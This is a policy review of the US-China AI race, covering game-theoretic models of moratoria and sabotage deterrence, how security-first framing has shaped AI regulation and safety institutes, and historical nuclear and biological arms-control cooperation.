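But Tan assumes that the rival will race, so he describes only the bad equilibrium of the stag hunt, in which both sides race. A warning shot could still matter if it convinced each government that the other was now frightened enough to stop. Tan also assumes that second place is worth almost nothing, which again depends on whether the first superintelligence would bring a lasting lead.

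### When a moratorium would be in a state's interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a paper from May 2026, ask when two self-interested states would both pause work on superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe and pausing none. If the rival pauses, a state should pause as well when

$$C\ge\frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)(1-P)-1$$

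$C$ is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence relative to the value of winning safely. $W$ is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing. A racer's safety level, $s$, is 0.85. $\sigma$ measures uncertainty about the technology, and $P$ is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice.

For two equal states with a $W$ of 1 and a $\sigma$ of 0.1, a mutual pause can last only if a catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between this threshold and a second one at about 8.9, each state will pause only if it expects the other to do so. Above the second, each state does better by pausing even if its rival races. If uncertainty doubles, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because sprinting no longer gives a state such a clear advantage.

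A large gap between the two states can produce an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "subversion", in which the leader does best to pause and the laggard does best to race. If the leader would win an equal contest 88 per cent of the time, this happens when catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as victory is good. The leader has room to be cautious, but the laggard's only hope is to neglect safety. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument that a comfortable lead makes for safety, because the danger may then come from the country that is behind.

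Under the model's "moratorium", however, one state still wins, but does so safely. A real ban would deny both states the prize, so the model fits an agreement to develop superintelligence carefully better than an agreement not to develop it. The model also makes the optimistic assumption that pausing removes all risk.

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control of AI is rising and making a moratorium more plausible. They rely mainly on Western expert statements, American polls, the Bletchley summit and the new safety institutes. But President Trump has revoked the American executive order they cite, and he publicly dismisses the worst scenarios. Their model depends on how leaders see the risk, which polls of citizens measure only indirectly. Two of the seven authors also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. That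 is a reason to look closely at how the team chose its evidence, though it doesn't affect the algebra.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect a voluntary moratorium to hold. Armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a pause, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They rely instead on "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a country would not try to gain a monopoly on superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

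The sabotage could escalate in steps, starting with spying. Hackers or bribed employees might secretly spoil a training run, so that the finished model performs poorly and nobody knows why. A bolder government could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply or, as a last resort, fire missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think defence is impractical. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

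In the worked example, the threat of sabotage would lower the value of racing alone. At a $d$ of 0.2 in the half-as-dangerous case, a lone racer expects 8.8. If successful sabotage would leave it with nothing, it does better to accept 5 whenever the rival's chance of success is above about 43 per cent. For the threat to work, the target must believe that the rival would attempt sabotage and would be likely to succeed.

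Rendall and colleagues doubt that a government would dare to attack a rival's AI project. Leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction will not risk much to prevent it, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over data centres that seem harmless. An attack would become more likely, they think, if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. But by then there might be little time to warn the other side, so deterrence would be least reliable in the situation it was designed for.

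A further problem, according to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), is that if developers can stop cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes will remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also wrote the paper with Rendall, and Dung co-wrote the moratorium paper, so the authorship of these three sources overlaps considerably.

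Deterrence would still require cooperation. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree on what each step of escalation means, avoid fortifying their data centres, keep chips from smugglers and accept inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary services, all of which takes considerable diplomacy. Preparing to sabotage a rival's data centres also creates a security dilemma, because the rival cannot know whether an intruder in its network is trying to prevent a monopoly or help win one.

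### Whether both countries are in the same race

Most of these models assume that both players want the same prize. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who blamed American companies for the race, rejects this assumption in a 2026 book chapter, "The Most Dangerous Fiction". In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of China racing America to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

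They largely agree with him. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they say that China, at least in public, does not talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. This fits China's "AI+" initiative, which aims to spread AI through the economy. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States may care more about building frontier models and China more about using them. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States has not raced consistently either, since it has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

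Chinese companies have more ambitious goals than those in the government's published plans. According to Roussel and colleagues, who take the example from critics of a moratorium, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A company's goals may differ from its government's, but private companies also build America's frontier models, so anyone who counts OpenAI's ambitions as evidence of an American race must count Alibaba's as evidence of a Chinese one. Ó hÉigeartaigh's thesis is therefore stronger about the Chinese state than about Chinese industry. It is also stronger about seeking lasting dominance than about wanting to build the best models.

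On balance, the evidence suggests that China is competing hard to build and use advanced AI, but it does not show a state-led race to superintelligence. If China is not already in such a race, an American decision to race could draw it in. Suppose that in the half-as-dangerous case, with a $d$ of 0.2, victory is worth 12 to the United States but only 6 to China. If America shows restraint, China gets 5 by doing the same and 3.4 by racing, so it shows restraint. If America races, China gets −1.6 by racing and −2 by holding back, so it races too. The United States would then conclude that it had been right all along, although its own decision had caused China to race. The numbers are invented, but Rendall and colleagues also fear that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold.

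China's aims could also change quickly if superintelligence seemed close. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts estimated an even chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, but many now expect artificial general intelligence within a decade. Rendall and colleagues add that the work of AI coding agents may already be an early stage of AI improving itself.

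If AI can do AI research, a country with more chips can run more researchers, and its lead in computing power may turn into a fast-growing lead in capability. Beijing could then no longer rely on catching up later by copying. It might put everything into a race, try to steal or sabotage American models, or seek an agreement while it still had something to offer. Short timelines would also make an agreement harder to keep. When Abraham and colleagues let their two countries choose again in every round until artificial general intelligence arrived, restraint was easier to sustain if it brought large benefits in the meantime and the technology was unlikely to arrive in any one round. A government that expects the decisive breakthrough next year would lose little future cooperation by cheating now.

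## What security-first framing has done to AI policy

Game-theoretic models take each state's beliefs about its rival as given, but leaders and voters form those beliefs partly from what politicians and companies tell them. Security-first framing, which presents AI mainly as a threat or an asset to one state's national security, may therefore change policy as well as describe it. Showing that it has requires a change in policy or opinion that follows the framing and that the rivalry itself does not explain.

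The effect of security-first framing is hard to isolate. The United States and China would compete over chips and models however the competition was described, and that competition could easily produce both the security language and the policy. So could an election or lobbying. The best evidence comes from randomised experiments, because all the participants live with the same rivalry and only the wording they see differs. A policy whose details make little sense as a response to China is weaker evidence, but still useful. A quotation from a lobbyist shows only that someone tried the argument, not that it changed policy.

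### The China race as an argument against regulation

Many people have invoked competition with China to argue against regulating technology companies. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that if it restricted American work in areas such as facial recognition, the country would fall behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer. His notes for the hearing, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Senators had called him to testify about a political consultancy's misuse of Facebook users' data, an issue that had little to do with China.

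In 2024 California's legislature considered Senate Bill 1047, which would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to lobby against the bill, warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his main objection in the veto message was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. The China argument may have contributed to the veto, but it did not stop California from regulating frontier models, which the state did a year later when Newsom signed Senate Bill 53.

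In its submission to the White House on the 2025 AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, according to Transformer. The proposals included faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data, all of which OpenAI would presumably have wanted even without a Chinese competitor. The company also wrote that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Even Anthropic, which usually favours safety rules, backed the effort to "maintain and strengthen America's dominance" and asked the government to remove regulatory barriers to rapid deployment.

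Gilad Abiri, who collects these submissions in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the reasoning behind them the "Regulation Sacrifice". On this view, a state should give up safety oversight now because the lead it gains will let it impose rules later. That makes sense only if the lead lasts, regulation slows developers down, and the extra speed improves security more than oversight would have. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so there may be no lasting lead to gain. This is a good point, although a supporter of racing would see the same shrinking gap as a reason to hurry. Abiri's reply on whether regulation slows developers is less secure, because most research on how rules affect innovation concerns environmental law.

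Both Abiri and Transformer have a position to defend. Abiri teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law and argues for stronger regulation. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation is concerned with catastrophic risks, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Transformer's article draws on a paper the journalist wrote with Transformer's editor, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and another colleague. These interests don't make the quotations false, but people who search for uses of the race argument will tend to miss the occasions when lawmakers heard it and were not persuaded.

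The clearest of those occasions came in 2025. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban warned that without it America would lose the AI race to China. The Senate rejected it by 99 to 1. Congressional leaders later considered attaching a similar measure to the annual defence bill. Americans opposed that plan by 57 per cent to 19 per cent in a YouGov poll described in the Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations*.

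Companies also cite the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that China cannot build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they pressed for more military spending on AI, and the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That increase fails the test, because armed forces facing a stronger rival would probably buy more AI however anyone described it. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", though the Senate vote suggests that this is an exaggeration.

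Abiri sees a similar pattern in Beijing. In 2023, Chinese regulators published draft rules for generative AI that would have required every service to get a licence in advance. The final version dropped that requirement but kept strict content rules and security assessments. This is weaker evidence than the American cases, because outsiders cannot see how Chinese officials reached the decision, and an ordinary wish to help a young industry would explain the change just as well.

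*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) is a more interesting attempt to separate the framing from the rivalry. Khlaaf and Myers West, who work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argue that talk of an AI arms race is lowering the safety standards for military AI. They point out that American engineers developed modern risk analysis during a real arms race with the Soviet Union. If rivalry alone lowered standards, it should have lowered them then. Yet Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people, and thought that society's decision-makers, not technologists, should settle how much risk was acceptable.

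The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because Starr's limit applied to power stations, while Khlaaf and Myers West are worried about weapons and targeting. They also document more arguments for lower standards than cases of armed forces adopting them. NATO has come closer to adopting them. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes its plan to bring in new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need, which accepts "some acquisition and procedural risks" in order to "win the technology adoption race". Still, the war in Ukraine gave NATO a reason to hurry regardless of any metaphor.

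### Institutes that dropped the word "safety"

On 14 February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and a partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said its work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

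The institute's focus did change, however. Kraus notes that in 2023 it had promised to study bias and misinformation. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported fears of a shift from safety towards national security. Kyle's reasons were partly competitive. In his written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) called on the democratic world to rally together "to maintain our leadership in AI".

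ORF Middle East, a think tank, distinguishes safety, which covers harm a system causes unintentionally, from security, which covers attacks or misuse by outsiders. By these definitions, the British institute moved towards security when it stopped working on bias. The distinction matters more for an AI that escapes its developer's control, because that can happen without any criminal or foreign power being involved.

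In June 2025, the US Department of Commerce announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). Within weeks, two commentators had interpreted the change differently. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group, described it as the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness.

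CAISI's list of tasks supports both of them. It still tests models for abilities that could help with hacking or biological and chemical weapons. But the US Department of Commerce also told it to assess rival countries' AI, look for hidden "backdoors" in it and report on the state of international competition. CAISI must also help ensure American dominance of international standards and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, including those that had treated it as a scientific partner in testing.

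The international network of such institutes, by contrast, dropped "safety" from its name without adding "security". It began in San Francisco in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the stated aim of "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025), the United States was still a member, alongside nine others including the EU, Japan and Kenya, but China was not. Technical work between these allies has continued under the new name. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* records that members have since met in Seoul and issued joint guidance on testing.

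Security-first framing may not have caused much of this in America. Lutnick presented the new name as an escape from security arguments, complaining that officials had for too long imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Kraus offers a better explanation, that many Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. This would explain the retreat from work on bias and misinformation without any reference to China.

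The wider retreat did not begin with President Trump either. Kraus points out that in late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for general-purpose models, although it had proposed such rules eighteen months earlier. In between, the French company Mistral had raised €105 million, and its co-founder Cédric O, a former minister, was warning that the EU's AI Act could kill the company. The three governments spoke of a "global race of AI", but they wanted European companies to have a place in it, and Mistral's strongest competitors were American. In June 2025 the G7 group of large democracies issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety". Commercial ambition explains a good deal of that change, and American pressure some of the rest.

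### Who may use the newest models

The events of June 2026 are better evidence. Early that month the White House published an executive order asking companies to let the government examine certain models before release and before any other partner. The arrangement is voluntary, but a classified threshold determines which models it covers, so outsiders cannot tell what the government considers dangerous. Ten days later Lutnick sent Anthropic the directive that led the company to switch off its two most advanced models. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, the directive barred every foreign national from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

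Rivalry with China does not explain these restrictions, because keeping a model from Beijing does not require cutting off Japanese banks or a French engineer at Anthropic's own offices. The stated reason was a flaw in the models' safeguards. A product-safety regulator might also have withdrawn the models until Anthropic fixed the flaw, but it would have had no reason to sort users by nationality. The government did so because it treated the flaw as a matter of national security and used export controls, which work by nationality.

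There are two other explanations. The United States had no general law for withdrawing an unsafe AI model, so officials may have used the only tool available and chosen security language to fit it. They were also in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government had designated the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic had sued. RUSI thinks Washington was partly making an example of it. Even so, the security claim gave the government the power to act within days and without a public hearing.

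RUSI objects less to the government seeing models early than to the secrecy of the rules. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to a model, but it does so under a published law that companies can challenge. RUSI adds that independent evaluators and network defenders need access too, and nobody has agreed on how much is enough. Without a common standard, each company has to negotiate with the government alone, and one that has just been labelled a risk is in no position to refuse. Companies were restricting access long before this, however. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use it for propaganda.

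The June measures excluded every country except the United States, and RUSI expects some of those countries to try to build their own models. In Britain, a group that includes the arms makers BAE Systems and Thales UK has announced a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", and the European Commission has proposed a package of measures for technological independence. Such plans take more than a few weeks to draw up, so the cut-off may have strengthened them but did not prompt them. RUSI expects other countries to rely more on open-weight models, which Washington cannot switch off. Many of the best are Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. The measures were meant to protect American security, but they could enlarge the market for Chinese AI.

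### What experiments and polls show

Experiments that vary the wording are scarce, and two come close to the question. The first appears in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report from a research centre on AI governance. All 2,000 American participants read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. The others read one of three short articles:

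- a nationalist article that urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China, quoting a senior security official;
- a warning that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, quoting Elon Musk;
- the same warning, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then rated their agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. The nationalist article made little difference to either answer. The article quoting Musk lowered agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, but the one quoting Hawking had no clear effect, and none of the articles did much to increase support for cooperation. Uneven non-response does not seem to explain these results, since GovAI's *Appendix C* shows that between 12 and 14 per cent of each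 group gave no opinion on military investment.

The experiment does not show that nationalist framing is harmless, because the control group had also read that an arms race was beginning. It therefore measured the effect of adding an argument to the race language, not the effect of the race language itself. The result for Musk is also hard to interpret, because Hawking's readers got the same warning about war. The messenger may have mattered more than the message, or one of six comparisons may have come out large by chance. The sturdier finding is that support for cooperation and support for military investment were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. Many participants did not see the two policies as mutually exclusive, and 29 per cent of those who favoured cooperation also favoured more military investment.

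Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025), in *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, reminded some Chinese internet users of the AI competition with the United States, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies, before asking about sharing personal data. The reminders made people more willing to share data with private companies, especially men and graduates, and Lee and colleagues think nationalism is the likely reason. The rivalry was the same for everybody and only the reminder differed, so the effect can be attributed to the reminder. The study concerns privacy, not the control of frontier AI, and people could say yes in the survey without handing over any data. Still, privacy is a safeguard, and people were more willing to give some of it up when reminded of the rivalry.

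Ordinary polls can't isolate the effect of the framing, but they show how far the public shares it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent of 2,000 Americans surveyed in spring 2025 rated the importance of leading the world in AI at six or more out of ten. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 per cent of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 called American leadership extremely or very important, including 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats, while 22 per cent called it not too or not at all important. The two surveys used different scales, so their figures can't be compared to show a decline. Three times as many people thought China was ahead as thought America was, although performance rankings put America ahead.

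People can want America to lead in AI and still support rules, and RAND did not ask them to choose between the two. Change Research, a polling firm, did ask in April 2026, and a majority of the 2,702 registered voters it surveyed preferred stricter regulation even if that might give China the lead (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). A survey of 2,299 voters a year earlier had a similar result, although most of those voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll with similar findings, but a coalition of artists' groups that campaigns on AI commissioned it.

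*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared seven countries and found support for regulating AI highest in China, Britain and the United States. This suggests that years of talk about an AI race have not turned the public against regulation, since China and the United States are the two countries in the race. Chinese respondents may be guarded when a survey touches on government policy, but that can't explain the American result. If security-first framing has weakened regulation, it has probably done so through officials and lobbyists, and against what most voters say they want.

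Military AI is a partial exception. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and found that those with hawkish views on foreign policy were more willing to support military AI. People who saw AI as risky were also more willing to support it, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that some respondents treat the danger as a reason for their own country to have such systems. These correlations do not show that rhetoric changed anyone's mind, but they do count against the hope that people who learn to fear AI will automatically want restraint. Still, the least popular use in all nine countries was a weapon that kills without human control.

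### Safeguards that security concerns produced

Security concerns have also preserved some safeguards. President Trump's officials distrust the phrase "AI safety", yet they kept the government's testing institute and directed it to look for hacking, biological and chemical dangers. The rivalry doesn't explain this very well, because it would give Washington a reason to test Chinese models, but testing American ones might slow the US down. The most likely explanation is that the administration takes weapons and cyberattacks seriously as security problems, whereas "safety" had become a partisan word.

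Industry support may have helped as well, because CAISI gives companies a single point of contact in government and tests their models only under voluntary agreements. A security mandate is narrower than a safety one, so it protects the tests that a defence official would value but not, for example, the study of bias.

The withdrawal of Anthropic's models had one constructive result. RUSI reports that the White House and the company began working on a framework for judging the severity of flaws in a model. An agreed scale would make it harder for a government to treat a minor flaw as an emergency, and would make incident reports easier to compare.

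The evidence on talks with China is mixed. Samm Sacks was at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its Action Plan. One Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, reported second-hand, but it bears directly on the test because the participant was objecting to the plan's wording, when American chip controls had already been in force for almost three years.

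On the other hand, Kraus notes that Britain held its first AI dialogue with China in the same year that it added "security" to its AI institute's name. Washington planned for Scott Bessent, who wants the United States alone to set the global standard, to lead its talks with Beijing, and the two governments have since agreed on an incident channel. This did not require Bessent to give up the security-first view, because keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists is a national security aim that China shares.

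## Cooperation between rivals on nuclear and biological weapons

Governments have often treated a technology as a matter of national security and still tried to work with their rivals to limit it. Nuclear and biological weapons provide the longest record of such attempts. Some lasted through severe crises, some collapsed within months, and at least one involved massive secret cheating.

### The plan to put atomic energy under international control

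The first attempt at cooperation came in 1944, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating joint control. According to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Bohr thought he had made an impression at their meeting, but he mainly made Roosevelt suspect him of being a security risk. That September two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Many in Washington preferred to believe that the American monopoly would last much longer. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

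In March 1946 a group of consultants that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer finished a detailed plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, for the State Department. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed a UN authority that would control all the world's uranium and other raw material for bombs. Only the authority could carry out work with military uses. It would spread its plants across many countries, so that no state would hold all of them if the scheme broke down. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

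Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen to lead the negotiations, presented a tougher version to the UN in June. The Baruch Plan barred countries from using their Security Council vetoes in atomic matters and threatened violators with "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". It also required the Soviet Union to allow a survey of its resources at the start, before the United States gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could collect the information and then withdraw. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He said Moscow had only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, and the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

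The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. All countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, though only the United States had any at the time. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

The Americans had reduced their army after the war and relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. The Soviet leadership saw extensive foreign access to its territory as a fundamental danger. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection scheme could have given the Americans enough information without seeming to Soviet leaders to threaten their state's existence. Scholars of arms control call this the trade-off between transparency and security, and it applies equally to inspections of a rival's AI laboratories.

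Papers from Stalin's files show that the Soviet position shifted a little. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a scientific adviser complained in October 1946 that the Soviet delegation appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but only within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. He had been running a crash programme to build a bomb since August 1945. Forty years later Gromyko had no doubt that Stalin would have kept building a bomb whatever was agreed, and said that Stalin expected Truman to keep the American bomb.

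The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals at the end of December, with ten votes in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union was set to veto them in the Security Council, so the plan was "a dead letter by early 1947", in the words of a US Department of Energy history. The number of atomic weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

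Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Relations were worsening over Iran and Eastern Europe, as Sears's theory of rivalry would predict. Policy was also muddled. Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, although other countries could have threatened war over a serious violation whatever the voting rules.

The failure of the Baruch and Gromyko proposals counts against Scott Bessent's view that a lead makes agreement easier. American officials expected to stay ahead for many years and saw little reason to offer better terms, while Stalin had a strong reason to catch up before signing. But both proposals sought to end all competition over the bomb, so their failure is weak evidence about more modest requests.

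### Sharing a lock with an enemy

One such request concerned permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without the right code, so that a thief or a rogue officer cannot use it. A country is safer if its enemy's weapons have these locks, but telling the enemy how to build them means discussing the insides of a bomb. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) compares four occasions on which the United States had to decide whether to share this kind of safety technology.

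| Country and period | Technology | Earlier contact between weapons engineers | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Simple locks | Very little | Shared |
| China, 1990–1999 | Complex locks | Visits, but no joint work on warheads | Withheld |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex locks | Very little | Withheld |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex safety and security systems | A joint experiment and laboratory visits | Shared |

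The United States helped the Soviet Union during the years of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis, but refused to help China in the 1990s, when the two countries were at peace and trading heavily. Political hostility alone does not explain this difference. Ding attributes it to the technology having become more complex.

The early devices were essentially combination locks, and Soviet engineers could design their own once they knew the idea. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, was able to describe it in a public speech in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, so the Soviet engineers did not need to meet an American.

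Later locks were built into the weapon's electronics, and trying to bypass one could disable the warhead. To fit such a lock, engineers must understand the particular warhead. Much of what they need is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working together and cannot fully write down. The two sides therefore have to cooperate closely for a long time, and each risks exposing its secrets to the other. Ding concludes that they will do this only if their engineers already trust each other.

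The American refusals fit this account, but other factors were also involved. Chinese specialists had asked for help with locks as early as the 1980s, when Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited their test site. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, writes that the Department of Energy refused because it said the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade such help. That reading was doubtful, because the treaty bans helping states without recognised nuclear arsenals to acquire weapons, and it recognises China's arsenal. The legal objection was much stronger for Pakistan, whose arsenal the treaty does not recognise. After the attacks of September 2001, Washington paid for training and equipment to guard Pakistan's weapons but did not share its most advanced locks. Pakistani officers also suspected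 that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their bombs.

Russia differed from China in ways other than trust between engineers. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, points out that Americans and Russians worked together as peers. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, but China only about 45, so China had much more to learn from any exchange. Russia was also in political and economic turmoil, and Americans feared that its nuclear material would be stolen. Four cases are too few to separate the effects of trust, equality and urgent need.

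Timing matters even more, because the United States shared complex technology with Russia only after the two had largely stopped being rivals. The one success at the height of a rivalry involved an idea simple enough for an official to explain in a speech. On this evidence, hostile states can pass on safety ideas but will rarely let their engineers build sensitive technology together.

Locks can also add risk, because a government that feels sure nobody can misuse its weapons may spread them more widely or keep them readier to fire. Ding's cases show when a state will share safety technology, but not whether sharing it made war less likely.

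### Measuring each other's explosions

American and Soviet weapons engineers first worked closely together in 1988. Their governments had agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb, but neither had ratified the treaty. Washington suspected Moscow of exceeding the limit and did not trust seismic measurements taken from far away.

In the Joint Verification Experiment, each side went to the other's test site and measured an explosion there. Soviet scientists came to Nevada in August, and Americans went to Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, in September. The Americans preferred to use a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed at which the cable shortened showed how powerful the explosion was. The Soviet side preferred seismic measurements. The two sides compared both methods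 on the same explosions, and in 1990 they agreed on new verification rules that allowed the treaty to take effect.

The experiment did not require either country to show the other a warhead design. It answered one narrow question, and both sides could check the instruments. People who met through it worked together again when the Soviet Union broke up three years later. But it took place under Mikhail Gorbachev, when both governments wanted better relations, so politicians deserve some of the credit given to the scientists.

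*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives a similar example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another that looked the same from outside, the SS-25. Inspectors told them apart without opening them, using a detector that measured the neutrons coming from the warheads.

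Such techniques allowed enemies to limit a rivalry without ending it. New START, signed in 2010, capped the deployed long-range warheads of the United States and Russia at 1,550 each. It lasted through Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, and the two governments extended it in 2021. But Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty, the last one limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Each country still has more than 5,000 nuclear weapons, according to Hecker, compared with perhaps 600 in China. China has refused to join three-way talks while its arsenal is so much smaller.

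Good verification let each side see that the other was complying with the treaty, but it gave neither government a reason to stay in it once they wanted to punish each other over something else.

### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was more ambitious than any of the nuclear treaties, because it banned a whole class of weapon. It prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins for hostile use. The United States had renounced such weapons in 1969, because President Nixon's government thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal and did not want to show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a similar scale.

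The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the convention, helped to administer it as one of its three depositaries, and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme. From the early 1970s, much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and other medical products. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

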